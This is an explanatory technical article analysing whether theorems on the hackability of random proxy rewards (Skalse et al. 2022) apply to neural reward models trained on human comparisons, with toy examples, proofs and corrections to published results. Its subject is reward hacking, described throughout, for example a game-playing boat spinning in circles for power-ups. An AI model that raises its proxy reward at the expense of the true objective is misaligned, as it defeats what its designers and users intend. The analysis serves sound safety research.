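# Do results about random proxy rewards apply to reward models trained on human preferences?

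## What are a proxy reward, a learned reward model and an unhackable pair?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the system's designers or users want. Designers can seldom write that function down, so they optimise a substitute, called the proxy reward. Sometimes the system's proxy reward rises while its true reward falls, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a boat in one racing game spun in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

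In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxies meet the strict condition that no change of behaviour that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Their main theorem implies that a proxy drawn at random from a smoothly spread distribution has probability zero of meeting this condition, in all but the smallest environments and for a system that may randomise its choices. A proxy fails the condition if even one possible change of behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. Training may not make any such change, so optimising the proxy can still be harmless.

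Developers of language models, though, train the proxy rather than drawing it at random. They train a neural network, called a learned reward model, on human judgements about which of two replies is better, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model usually starts out as a pretrained language model, so both the pretraining and the human judgements shape its scores. To tell whether a theorem about almost all proxies applies to such a proxy, we need exact definitions of several terms that researchers often use loosely.

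### Policies, visit counts and expected return

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions.

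The visit counts of a policy π record how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state:

F_π(s, a) = the expected sum of γ^t over all steps t at which π takes action a in state s.

The expected return J(π), by which one compares policies, is the inner product of the reward function R and the visit counts. One multiplies them entry by entry and adds up over all states and actions:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F_π(s, a).

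With one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the discounts 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so a policy that picks the first action 70% of the time has visit counts of 7 and 3. If the actions pay 2 and 1, the policy's expected return is 7 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 17. Expected return is therefore linear in the visit counts. Each policy can be drawn as a point and each reward function as a direction, and the order of the policies depends only on how far their points lie along that direction.

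Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way to fit a language model into this setting. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action. An episode lasts one step because the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote, so discounting has no effect. The visit count of a prompt and a reply is then the probability of the prompt times the probability that the policy gives that reply to it, and expected return is the average score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which restates the definitions of Skalse and colleagues, gives the same formula for the case γ = 0, in which only the first step counts. A cap on length keeps the number of replies finite but very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^4,699 replies of exactly 1,000 tokens.

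A finer description is also common, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, as in Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so both descriptions cover the same policies, and the choice between them does not affect anything below.

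### Hackable, unhackable, equivalent and trivial

All four terms are defined relative to a policy set, which is the set of policies used to compare two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with expected returns J₁ and J₂. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the terms with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the policy set contains eight deterministic policies, one for each combination of rooms.

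- Hackable: the set contains two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). A proxy that pays 1 for the attic and nothing else ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, while the true reward ranks it below, 1 to 2.
- Unhackable: the set contains no such two policies. A proxy that pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, ties some policies that the true reward separates, but reverses none.
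- Equivalent: J₁ and J₂ put all the policies in the same order, ties included. A proxy that pays 2 per room is equivalent to the true reward.
- Trivial: a single reward function gives every policy in the set the same return. A proxy that pays nothing for any room is trivial.

The definition of a hackable pair is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which function is the proxy. It also ignores the size of a reversal, so a tiny one counts as much as a large one. A pair is unhackable if the two functions are equivalent or if either is trivial. The theorem concerns whether other unhackable pairs exist.

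Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two are equivalent. The abstract of their 2022 paper omits the exception for equivalent functions, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeats the theorem in that form. Without the exception the statement is false, since a non-constant true reward and its double form an unhackable pair. Equivalence is the interesting case for a learned reward model, because training on human comparisons is supposed to bring the model closer to equivalence with the true reward.

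Whether a pair is unhackable depends just as much on which policies are allowed. If the cleaning robot can randomise, the attic-and-bedroom proxy is no longer unhackable. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The two functions therefore rank the two robots in opposite order. Language models choose their replies by sampling, so their policies are normally randomised.

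### How developers train a reward model

The rules of a board game define its reward, but language generation has no built-in reward, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, so developers have to build one from data. They collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose the better of two replies than to write an ideal one. For each prompt x, the language model produces two replies, and an annotator marks the one they prefer.

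A statistical model then connects choices to scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers reply y to reply y′ is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). A pair contributes 0.13 to this average if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

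According to Lambert, developers commonly build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score. They usually train on the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, whose recipe others copied, on about 33,000 prompts. The comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible replies, so the scores for the rest have to come from the pretrained network.

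The likelihood contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the fit. This amount can differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore determine the relative scores of replies to the same prompt, but not the zero point of each prompt's scale.

Learned reward models are one of several kinds of proxy now in use. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) discuss them alongside AI judges, which replace human annotators, and programmatic checks such as unit tests. Unlike learned reward models, unit tests are not fitted to preferences, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

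### Training the policy with a KL penalty

Once the reward model exists, developers freeze it and train the language model, now in the role of the policy, to raise its scores. They rarely let it chase the score without restraint. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which policy training starts:

maximise the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

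KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the replies that π gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point of their own training method. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by an exponential of its score and then normalises:

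p(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all replies, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute p into the objective. For each prompt it becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ p). The policy has no influence on β log Z(x), and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes where the divergence vanishes, at π = p.

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary reply 90% of the time and an odd one 10%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the odd reply's probability rises to 23%. With β = 0.25 it rises to 86%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. A small β thus comes close to optimising the proxy without limit. But a reply the reference policy never gives keeps probability zero, however high its score.

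Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Such functions imply the same preferences, have the same optimum and order all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues use a wider definition, which requires only the same order of policies. Doubling a reward function, for example, keeps that order, but it makes the implied preferences sharper and moves the optimum as far as halving β would. From here on, "equivalent" has the wider meaning.

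### Measure zero, and priors over functions

A line in a plane has length but no area, so mathematicians say it has measure zero. If a dart lands at a random point in the plane, with the probability spread smoothly over some region, it has probability zero of landing exactly on the line. The line still contains infinitely many points, and probability zero does not mean the dart can't hit one.

Reward functions form a space of this kind. Each is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that these lists fill the whole of a Euclidean space. For example, a prompt might have three possible replies with true scores 0, 1 and 2. Adding the same number to every score changes no ranking, so we can fix the first score at 0 and plot any reward function in the plane using the other two. The true reward is then the point (1, 2). If the policy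 set contains every way of randomising among the replies, the proxies equivalent to the true reward are its positive multiples, such as (2, 4) or (0.5, 1). These form a half-line from the origin, which has no area.

A random proxy is drawn from a prior over functions, which is a probability distribution whose draws are whole functions rather than single numbers. One way to draw a proxy is to pick the score of each reply independently from a bell curve. Another is to pick the initial weights of a neural network at random, train it on a random sample of comparisons, and keep the resulting function. Each procedure defines a prior over proxies, and the two priors may favour very different functions.

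A prior that has a density, such as the bell-curve prior, gives probability zero to every set of measure zero, including the half-line of equivalent proxies. A prior that draws only from the half-line has no density in the plane, so the dart argument does not apply to it. A prior can also have a density and still put 99.9% of its probability in a thin band around the half-line. Its draws are then almost always close to the true reward, even though the probability of drawing an equivalent proxy is zero.

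### Three claims of different strength

Discussions of reward hacking run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Existence: the true reward and a particular proxy rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders.
- Genericity: existence holds for every proxy outside a set of measure zero.
- Harm: training on the proxy makes the true reward fall.

The three-reply example shows that a pair can be hackable even when training on the proxy does no harm. If the proxy scores the replies 0, 1 and 2.1, just off the half-line, a policy that always gives the middle reply earns 1 on both functions. A policy that gives the best reply 49% of the time and the worst 51% earns 0.98 on the true reward and 1.029 on the proxy. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable. Yet unlimited training on this proxy produces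 the best reply every time, and the true reward of the KL-regularised optimum keeps rising as β shrinks, because both functions rank the three replies in the same order. If the proxy instead scores the replies 3, 1 and 2, the pair is also hackable by the same definition, but unlimited training produces the worst reply.

Skalse and colleagues concede much of this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A misordered pair counts against a proxy even when it involves an elaborate behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which training would be very unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

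However, the same paper later calls learned rewards "almost certainly hackable" and concludes that nobody can safely optimise them. This infers harm directly from a result about almost all reward functions, and it treats a trained reward model as a typical reward function. Wang and colleagues go further and report the formal definition as a case where optimising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. The definition requires only that there are two policies which the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, whether or not any training run would move from one to the other.

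## What do the theorems prove, and where does randomness enter?

The main result of Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1, applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a policy set contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. The theorem covers every such pair and involves no probability distribution, so a conclusion about random proxies requires adding one.

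A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities are also in the set. If a prompt has three possible replies, for example, each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic policies. A small disc inside the triangle, without its edge, is an open set. A finite set of points contains no open set, and neither does a line across the triangle. The set of all stochastic policies does contain one, namely the set of policies that give every action a positive probability.

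### Why unhackable functions have to be equivalent

The theorem has a short proof in the one-step setting that describes language models. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions R₁ and R₂ are unhackable over all stochastic policies. Then some policy π_top maximises both returns, J₁ and J₂. Among the policies that maximise J₁, let π_top be one with the highest J₂. Any policy with a higher J₂ would have a lower J₁, which would make the pair hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy π_bottom minimises both returns.

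Let π_λ follow π_top with probability λ and π_bottom otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, J₁ and J₂ each rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. So every policy π has the same J₁ as π_α for some α, and the same J₂ as π_β for some β. If α were smaller than β, the mixture with λ halfway between them would have a higher J₁ than π but a lower J₂. If α were larger, the reverse would hold. Neither can happen if the pair is unhackable, so α = β for every policy, and J₁ and J₂ rank all policies in the same order.

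The argument works only if π_λ is in the policy set. In a one-step setting it is, since mixing two policies mixes their reply probabilities. Skalse and colleagues use the argument for policies that can take the past into account, and they use the example of a hallway to show why it fails for policies without memory. A mixture of "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction once and keeps to it, but a policy without memory must choose again at every step.

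Their general proof therefore works with visit counts, in three steps.

The first step shows that an open set of policies gives an open set of visit counts. The visit counts of a policy π are F_π(s, a) = w(s) · π(a | s), where w(s) is how often π visits state s, with discounting. A policy that gives every action a positive probability reaches every state, so w(s) is never zero, and dividing F_π(s, a) by w(s) recovers the policy. Different policies in an open set therefore have different visit counts. The visit counts have |S||A| entries, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, but they obey one balance equation per state, which sets the visits to that state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. This leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, the same as the number of free action probabilities. A continuous one-to-one map between spaces of equal dimension takes open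 sets to open sets, by a theorem of topology called invariance of domain.

The second step compares the two reward functions at a point inside this open set. Under each reward function, the visit counts with the same return as the point form a flat surface through it. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at the point and divide the space around it into wedges. In one wedge, R₁ gives a higher return than at the point and R₂ gives a lower one. Because the set is open, some policy has visit counts in that wedge, so the pair is hackable. The two surfaces must therefore coincide for any unhackable pair.

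The third step extends this to the whole policy set. Suppose two policies tie under R₁. If we shrink the difference between their visit counts until it fits inside the open set, linearity preserves the tie, and because the surfaces coincide there, it is also a tie under R₂. By linearity, the original two policies then also tie under R₂. So R₁ and R₂ tie exactly the same pairs of policies, and since they never rank a pair in opposite orders, they order all policies identically.

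If the proxy is non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward, the wedge in the second step exists at every policy that gives all actions a positive probability, so each such policy has neighbours with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches Theorem 1 differently, by comparing the gradients of the two returns at each policy. Unless the gradients point the same way everywhere, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. But training does not pick a neighbour at random. A small step in visit-count space straight along the proxy's direction raises the true reward whenever the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, and Theorem 1 guarantees only that the angle is not zero.

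### Smaller policy sets

The set of all stochastic policies includes many that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues consider two ways to leave such policies out. One keeps only the policies whose return is within ε of the best, for some ε > 0. The other keeps only the nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, for some δ < 1. Their Corollary 2 states that any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on either set are still equivalent on it, because both sets contain an open set.

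To find the open set, we can start from a deterministic policy and add a little randomness. With three actions and δ = 0.99, a policy that spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the actions still gives its most likely action 99.3%, so all sufficiently similar policies stay above 99%. The corollary is correct, but its printed proof mistakenly requires the random share to be larger than δ, when it has to be small.

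Theorem 1 also applies when policies must stay close to a reference policy, as long as the reference policy gives every reply a positive probability. All small enough changes to the reference policy then keep the KL divergence below any given limit, so the policies within the limit contain an open set.

Restricting the policies can still limit how much true return a reversal loses. If both policies are within ε of the best true return, switching from one to the other loses at most ε. This bound does not hold if the policies are instead within ε of the best proxy return, because policies with nearly the highest proxy return can have very different true returns. Skalse and colleagues are interested in this second case because they would not expect a good learning algorithm to learn policies with a low proxy return.

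For finite policy sets, by contrast, Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that any true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The paper's cleaning robot has a finite policy set if it can't randomise. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy reward is 1 for each. The proxy ignores the differences between the rooms but never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. If the kitchen's true reward is 3, however, the true reward and proxy become a hackable pair. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen under the proxy, 2 to 1, but lower under the true reward, 2.5 to 3.

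The proof of Theorem 2 gradually changes the true reward R₁ into its opposite, −R₁. Every strict comparison between policies must pass through a tie before it reverses. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a first point on the path at which two policies that R₁ separates become tied. No comparison has reversed by then, so the reward function at that point is unhackable with R₁, but the new tie means that it is not equivalent to R₁. The path only has to avoid trivial reward functions, under which all the policies tie. The construction is of little use to a designer because it starts from the true reward.

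As published in 2022, the theorem requires only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not quite enough and adds the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and with only two policies the original theorem fails for any non-trivial true reward. A non-trivial proxy must prefer one of the two policies, so it is equivalent to the true reward if they agree and hackable if they disagree. The original theorem also fails for a robot that can follow one routine on 20%, 50% or 80% of days and a second routine on the rest, because any reward that gives two of these three policies the same value gives the third that value too.

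The original proof gives the set of trivial functions one dimension too few, because it treats the policies' common return as fixed when it can take any value. If the visit counts lie on one line, the trivial functions separate R₁ from −R₁, so every path between the two has to cross them. With three policies whose visit counts don't lie on one line, the trivial functions have at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space, so a path can go around them. The correction doesn't affect Theorem 1, and the 2026 paper calls it minor.

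Some infinite policy sets contain no open set, and for these the answer varies. One example is a policy A together with all mixtures of two worse policies B and C. A proxy that ranks A first and ties B with C is unhackable with respect to a true reward that ranks them A, B, C. Skalse and colleagues also give a similar set on which such a proxy is hackable, and they leave the general case open. The general case matters for language models because a network with billions of weights cannot produce every possible assignment of probabilities to 10^4,699 replies.

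### From every proxy to almost every proxy

Theorem 1 proves that if a proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-trivial true reward over all stochastic policies, it is either trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The probability that a random proxy is unhackable therefore depends on how much of the space of reward functions such proxies occupy.

A reward function is a list of |S||A| numbers, but some changes to the list don't affect how it ranks policies. One such change, called potential shaping, starts with any choice of a number Φ(s) for each state. The reward for each action is then increased by the discounted expected value of Φ in the next state, minus Φ in the current state. Over time these additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence. In the one-step setting, potential shaping means adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt.

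*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a function F leaves the order of policies unchanged for every reward exactly when F is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. *STARC* (2023) shows, in a slightly more general setting, that the trivial functions form a linear subspace. This subspace has |S| dimensions, one for each value of Φ. Removing it leaves |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, as many as the visit counts have.

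Let r be the part of a reward function that remains. It determines every comparison between policies:

J(π) − J(π′) = r · (F_π − F_π′).

Two non-zero vectors r₁ and r₂ rank all policies the same way exactly when r₂ = c · r₁ for some c > 0. If they point in different directions, the wedge argument produces a reversal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states the same result for rewards that can also depend on the next state. Two such reward functions rank policies the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that average to zero over the possible next states.

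The proxies that are unhackable with a given non-trivial true reward r are therefore

{ c · r : c ≥ 0 }.

The positive values of c give the equivalent proxies, and c = 0 gives the trivial ones. Together they form a closed half-line from the origin. A half-line has measure zero in two or more dimensions, so if |S|(|A| − 1) is at least 2, a proxy drawn from any prior with a density has probability zero of being unhackable with r.

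The exception is an environment with one state and two actions, such as a single prompt with two possible replies. Only one dimension remains there, and the half-line fills half of it. If the proxy's scores for the two replies are independent draws from the same bell curve, it scores the better reply higher with probability 1/2. When it does, it is unhackable. Theorem 1 still holds, but in this case it is false that almost all proxies are hackable.

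The half-line also fixes the proportions between prompts, so a reward model can be hackable even if each prompt has only two replies and the better one always scores higher. Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, each with a good reply and a bad one, and the good reply's true reward is 1 higher on both. A reward model scores the good reply 1 higher on the first prompt and 1.2 higher on the second. It ranks both pairs correctly, but (1, 1.2) is not a multiple of (1, 1). One policy gives the good reply only on the first prompt. Another gives it only on the second, and only 90% of the time. Switching from the first policy to the second lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0.45 but raises the proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.54.

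However, the proxies a learning process produces need not follow a prior with a density. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* gives an idealised example. Suppose a learning algorithm assumes that people are more likely to take an action the more valuable it is, according to a particular exponential formula. If people do behave that way, the algorithm is guaranteed to learn a reward function that orders all policies as the true reward does, so the learned reward always lies on the half-line.

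### The cleaning robot under three priors

The cleaning robot is simple enough to calculate what a prior does and does not affect. Let the true reward be 1 for each clean room, or [1, 1, 1], and let the proxy pay a random weight for each room. Consider three priors, each of which draws the three weights independently:

- uniformly between −1 and 1, so that the proxy is as likely to penalise cleaning a room as to reward it;
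- uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the proxy always rewards cleaning but may get the relative importance of the rooms badly wrong;
- uniformly between 2/3 and 4/3, so that each weight is within 1/3 of the truth.

Between any two of the eight deterministic policies, the true reward prefers the one that cleans more rooms, so the proxy is unhackable among these policies if it never strictly prefers the one that cleans fewer. Rooms that both policies clean cancel out, so the proxy meets this condition if no weight is greater than the sum of the other two, as with the side lengths of a triangle (including flat triangles). This also rules out negative weights.

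Under the second prior, the attic's weight exceeds the sum of the other two with probability 1/6. The same is true of the bedroom's weight and the kitchen's. No two of these events can happen together, so the proxy is unhackable with probability 1 − 3/6 = 1/2. Under the first prior, all three weights are positive with probability 1/8, and half of those cases satisfy the condition, so the probability is 1/16. Under the third prior, the largest possible weight is 4/3 and the other two add up to at least 4/3, so the proxy is always unhackable.

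If the robot can randomise, the proxy is unhackable only if all three weights are equal and not negative. The unhackable proxies form a half-line in the three-dimensional space of weights, and all three priors give that half-line probability zero. Even the third prior, which never produces a hackable proxy for deterministic policies, almost always produces one for stochastic policies.

The policy that maximises the proxy cleans every room with a positive weight. Under the first prior, it cleans each room with probability 1/2, so it earns an average true reward of 1.5, no more than a robot that picks a combination of rooms at random. Under the other two priors, it cleans all three rooms every time.

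| Prior on each weight | Unhackable, deterministic policies | Unhackable, stochastic policies | Average number of reversed pairs, out of 22 | Average true reward of the proxy's best policy, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1/16 | 0 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Uniform on [2/3, 4/3] | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The fourth column shows how many pairs of deterministic policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, out of the 22 pairs whose true rewards differ. Under the first prior, the proxy misorders half of them on average. Under the second, it can misorder only the three pairs that compare one room with the other two.

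For stochastic policies, then, whether a reversal exists does not depend on the prior, provided the prior has a density, so we learn nothing about the proxy from knowing that one exists. But the prior almost entirely determines how many comparisons the proxy gets wrong and what happens when a robot optimises it.

They also depend on what the robot can do. Under the second prior, the proxy might have the weights [0.9, 0.3, 0.2], which is harmless if the robot has time to clean the whole house. If it has time only for the attic or for the two smaller rooms, it will choose the attic and get a true reward of 1 instead of 2. With this restriction, the second prior leads to the worse choice with probability 1/6, and the third prior never does.

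### From the theorem to learned rewards

In their discussion, Skalse and colleagues apply their result to reward functions learned from data. They call such rewards "almost certainly hackable" and unsafe to optimise, and recommend using them only to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it. They also expect reward functions for narrow tasks always to be hackable with respect to a reward function that expresses broad human values.

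Theorem 1 applies to each proxy individually, so the claim that learned rewards are hackable doesn't need a prior with a density. We only need to believe that a particular reward model is neither trivial nor exactly equivalent to the true reward. That is easy to believe of a model trained on a limited number of noisy comparisons, since one score difference in the wrong proportion breaks equivalence. The conclusion still requires a policy set that contains an open set.

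The much stronger claim that nobody can safely optimise learned rewards does not follow. It would follow if "safely" meant that no reversal exists anywhere in the policy set, but by that standard it is also unsafe to optimise a proxy from the third prior, even though a robot that does so cleans the whole house every time. To show that optimising a learned reward does harm, one would need to know which reversals the reward contains and whether training is likely to reach them.

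Skalse and colleagues discuss much of this in their section on limitations, where they call their own definition "arguably too strict". They worry that training might find a simple behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward early on, while both rewards are still rising, and lead the designers to trust the proxy. Further optimisation of the proxy would then lower the true reward. They acknowledge that, as of 2022, developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. In their introduction, they state that the conservative definitions weaken the conclusion about learned rewards.

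They suggest two ways to relax the definition. One is to count a reversal only if the two policies differ in true reward by more than some tolerance ε. In the cleaning example, the prior matters again if a reversal counts only when it lowers true reward by more than one room's worth. The probability that the proxy has no such reversal over all stochastic policies is then 1/16, 1/2 and 1 under the three priors, the same as for deterministic policies under the strict definition. For a proxy with weights [1.2, 1, 0.9], no change of behaviour that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward by more than 0.3. The other suggestion is to weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them, which would require a model of the training process as well as a prior over proxies.

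Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the criticism more bluntly in *Correlated Proxies*, calling the definition "clearly too restrictive" because only a rescaled copy of the true reward can satisfy it. To distinguish reasonable proxies from unrelated ones, they propose a definition based on correlation with the true reward under a base policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also describes the all-or-nothing definition as restrictive, since small and rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

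Skalse and colleagues argue for a strict definition because researchers understand the optimisation of deep networks poorly, and a trained system may suddenly find a much better way to raise its proxy reward. An unhackable proxy would be safe whatever path training took. Theorem 1 shows that no proxy can offer this guarantee unless it is equivalent to the true reward. It doesn't show that weaker guarantees are unavailable, or that proxies without any guarantee usually fail.

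Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also find the definition "particularly strict", but they get a positive result from it by limiting the policy set to a reference policy and the best policy for the proxy. Their method starts with a hand-written reward function and learns a correction from human comparisons of the two policies' behaviour. Under strong assumptions, including that the comparisons cover every pair of behaviours the two policies can produce, they prove that the best policy for the corrected proxy eventually earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The corrected proxy and the true reward are then unhackable on this policy set. With so few policies, unhackability comes close to what designers want to know, which is whether optimising the proxy leaves them worse off than before.

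In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward function with a randomly initialised neural network. They tried this only in one small grid world, where their method failed to reach near-optimal performance. The method had succeeded there with hand-written proxies, even one that penalised a third of the outcomes it should have rewarded, though that one required more comparisons. Theorem 1 does not distinguish between these starting points, because the flawed hand-written proxies and a random network are all hackable over the set of all stochastic policies.

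## Does the measure-zero claim hold for a reward model that is a trained network?

The step from "every proxy" to "almost every proxy" assumed a prior with a density over reward functions, which training a neural network does not supply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible replies of exactly ten tokens. A reward function for this prompt assigns a number to each reply, so it is a point in a space of about 10^47 dimensions. A large reward model has perhaps 10^10 trainable parameters, so it can represent almost none of these functions. A sceptic can object that the volume of the functions it cannot represent is irrelevant to it.

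### The dimension count

Researchers call the set of functions that a network can represent its neuromanifold. The neuromanifold of a network with d parameters has at most d dimensions, so it can't cover a function space of higher dimension, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) points out.

The set of all reward functions that a standard network can represent has measure zero. Proving this takes more than a difference in dimension, since a continuous curve can fill a square. The proof also uses the fact that a standard network's scores are locally Lipschitz in its parameters, which means that near any parameter setting they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the parameters. If we pad each list of 10^10 parameters with zeros until it has 10^47 entries, the padded lists lie in a flat slice of the larger space, and that slice has zero volume.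 By a 1973 lemma of Rader's, which *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) restates, a locally Lipschitz map between spaces of equal dimension sends sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume, so the reward functions that these parameters produce also have zero volume.

The number of parameters can overstate the dimension of the set of functions a network can represent, because different settings sometimes give the same function. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows that the count is exact for tanh networks with one hidden layer, once those with redundant neurons are excluded. With d inputs, n hidden neurons and d′ outputs, the functions computed by the remaining networks form a smooth surface of nd + n + nd′ + d′ dimensions, one for each parameter. For 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, that is 1,201 dimensions.

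The half-line of unhackable proxies has zero volume in the space of reward functions, but so does the neuromanifold, the set of all reward models that developers could train. A prior over trained reward models puts all its probability on the neuromanifold, so it has no density in the space of reward functions. The zero volume of the unhackable proxies therefore does not rule out the possibility that every representable reward model is equivalent to the true reward.

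Two toy networks show what volume misses. Take again the three replies with true scores 0, 1 and 2. With the proxy's first score fixed at 0, the equivalent proxies are the positive multiples of (1, 2). Each network has a single parameter θ:

- The straight network gives the other two replies the scores (θ, 2θ). It is equivalent to the true reward whenever θ is positive.
- The curved network gives them the scores (θ, θ²). It is equivalent only at θ = 2, where the scores are (2, 4), and trivial at θ = 0.

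The reward functions that each network can produce cover no area. If θ is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, however, the straight network is equivalent to the true reward with probability 1/2 and the curved one with probability zero. The dart argument fails in the space of reward functions, as the sceptic says, but the question can be answered in the space of parameters, where training starts from a distribution that has a density.

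The dimension count does not rule out a network that represents the true reward. Ruling it out would require treating the true reward as a random draw from the larger space, which is the same mistake as treating the proxy as one.

### Densities over parameters

Developers normally draw a new network's parameters from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. Both have a density, so they give probability zero to every set of measure zero, a property called absolute continuity. This holds even though training favours some parameters over others. A bell curve centred on θ = 2 with a width of one millionth still gives the exact value 2 a probability of zero, although nearly all its draws lie within a few millionths of 2. The conclusion fails only if a distribution gives positive probability to a set of measure zero, for example by setting θ to exactly 2 in 1% of cases.

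The remaining task is to find out how much of parameter space gives an equivalent reward model. Let R be the true reward and r_θ the reward model's score. Pick two replies a and b to one prompt that R scores differently, and two replies c and d to the same prompt or another. Define

h(θ) = [R(a) − R(b)] · [r_θ(c) − r_θ(d)] − [R(c) − R(d)] · [r_θ(a) − r_θ(b)].

If the reward model is equivalent to R or trivial, all its score differences are the same multiple of the true ones, so h(θ) = 0 for every choice of replies. So if h(θ) ≠ 0 for even one choice, the pair is hackable over all stochastic policies. In the three-reply example, comparing the second and third replies with the first gives h(θ) = 2θ − 2θ = 0 for the straight network and h(θ) = θ² − 2θ for the curved one.

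The two cases are typical of real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are examples. A real-analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. If the scores are real-analytic in the parameters, h is too, because it is a weighted sum of scores. So the set of parameter settings where h(θ) = 0 has measure zero, unless h is zero for every setting.

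The dichotomy can fail for functions with a kink, such as the activation function ReLU, max(0, x). Suppose a network gives the scores (θ, 2θ + max(0, θ − 1)). Then h is zero for every θ up to 1 and positive above 1, so the network is equivalent to the true reward on the interval from 0 to 1 but not above it.

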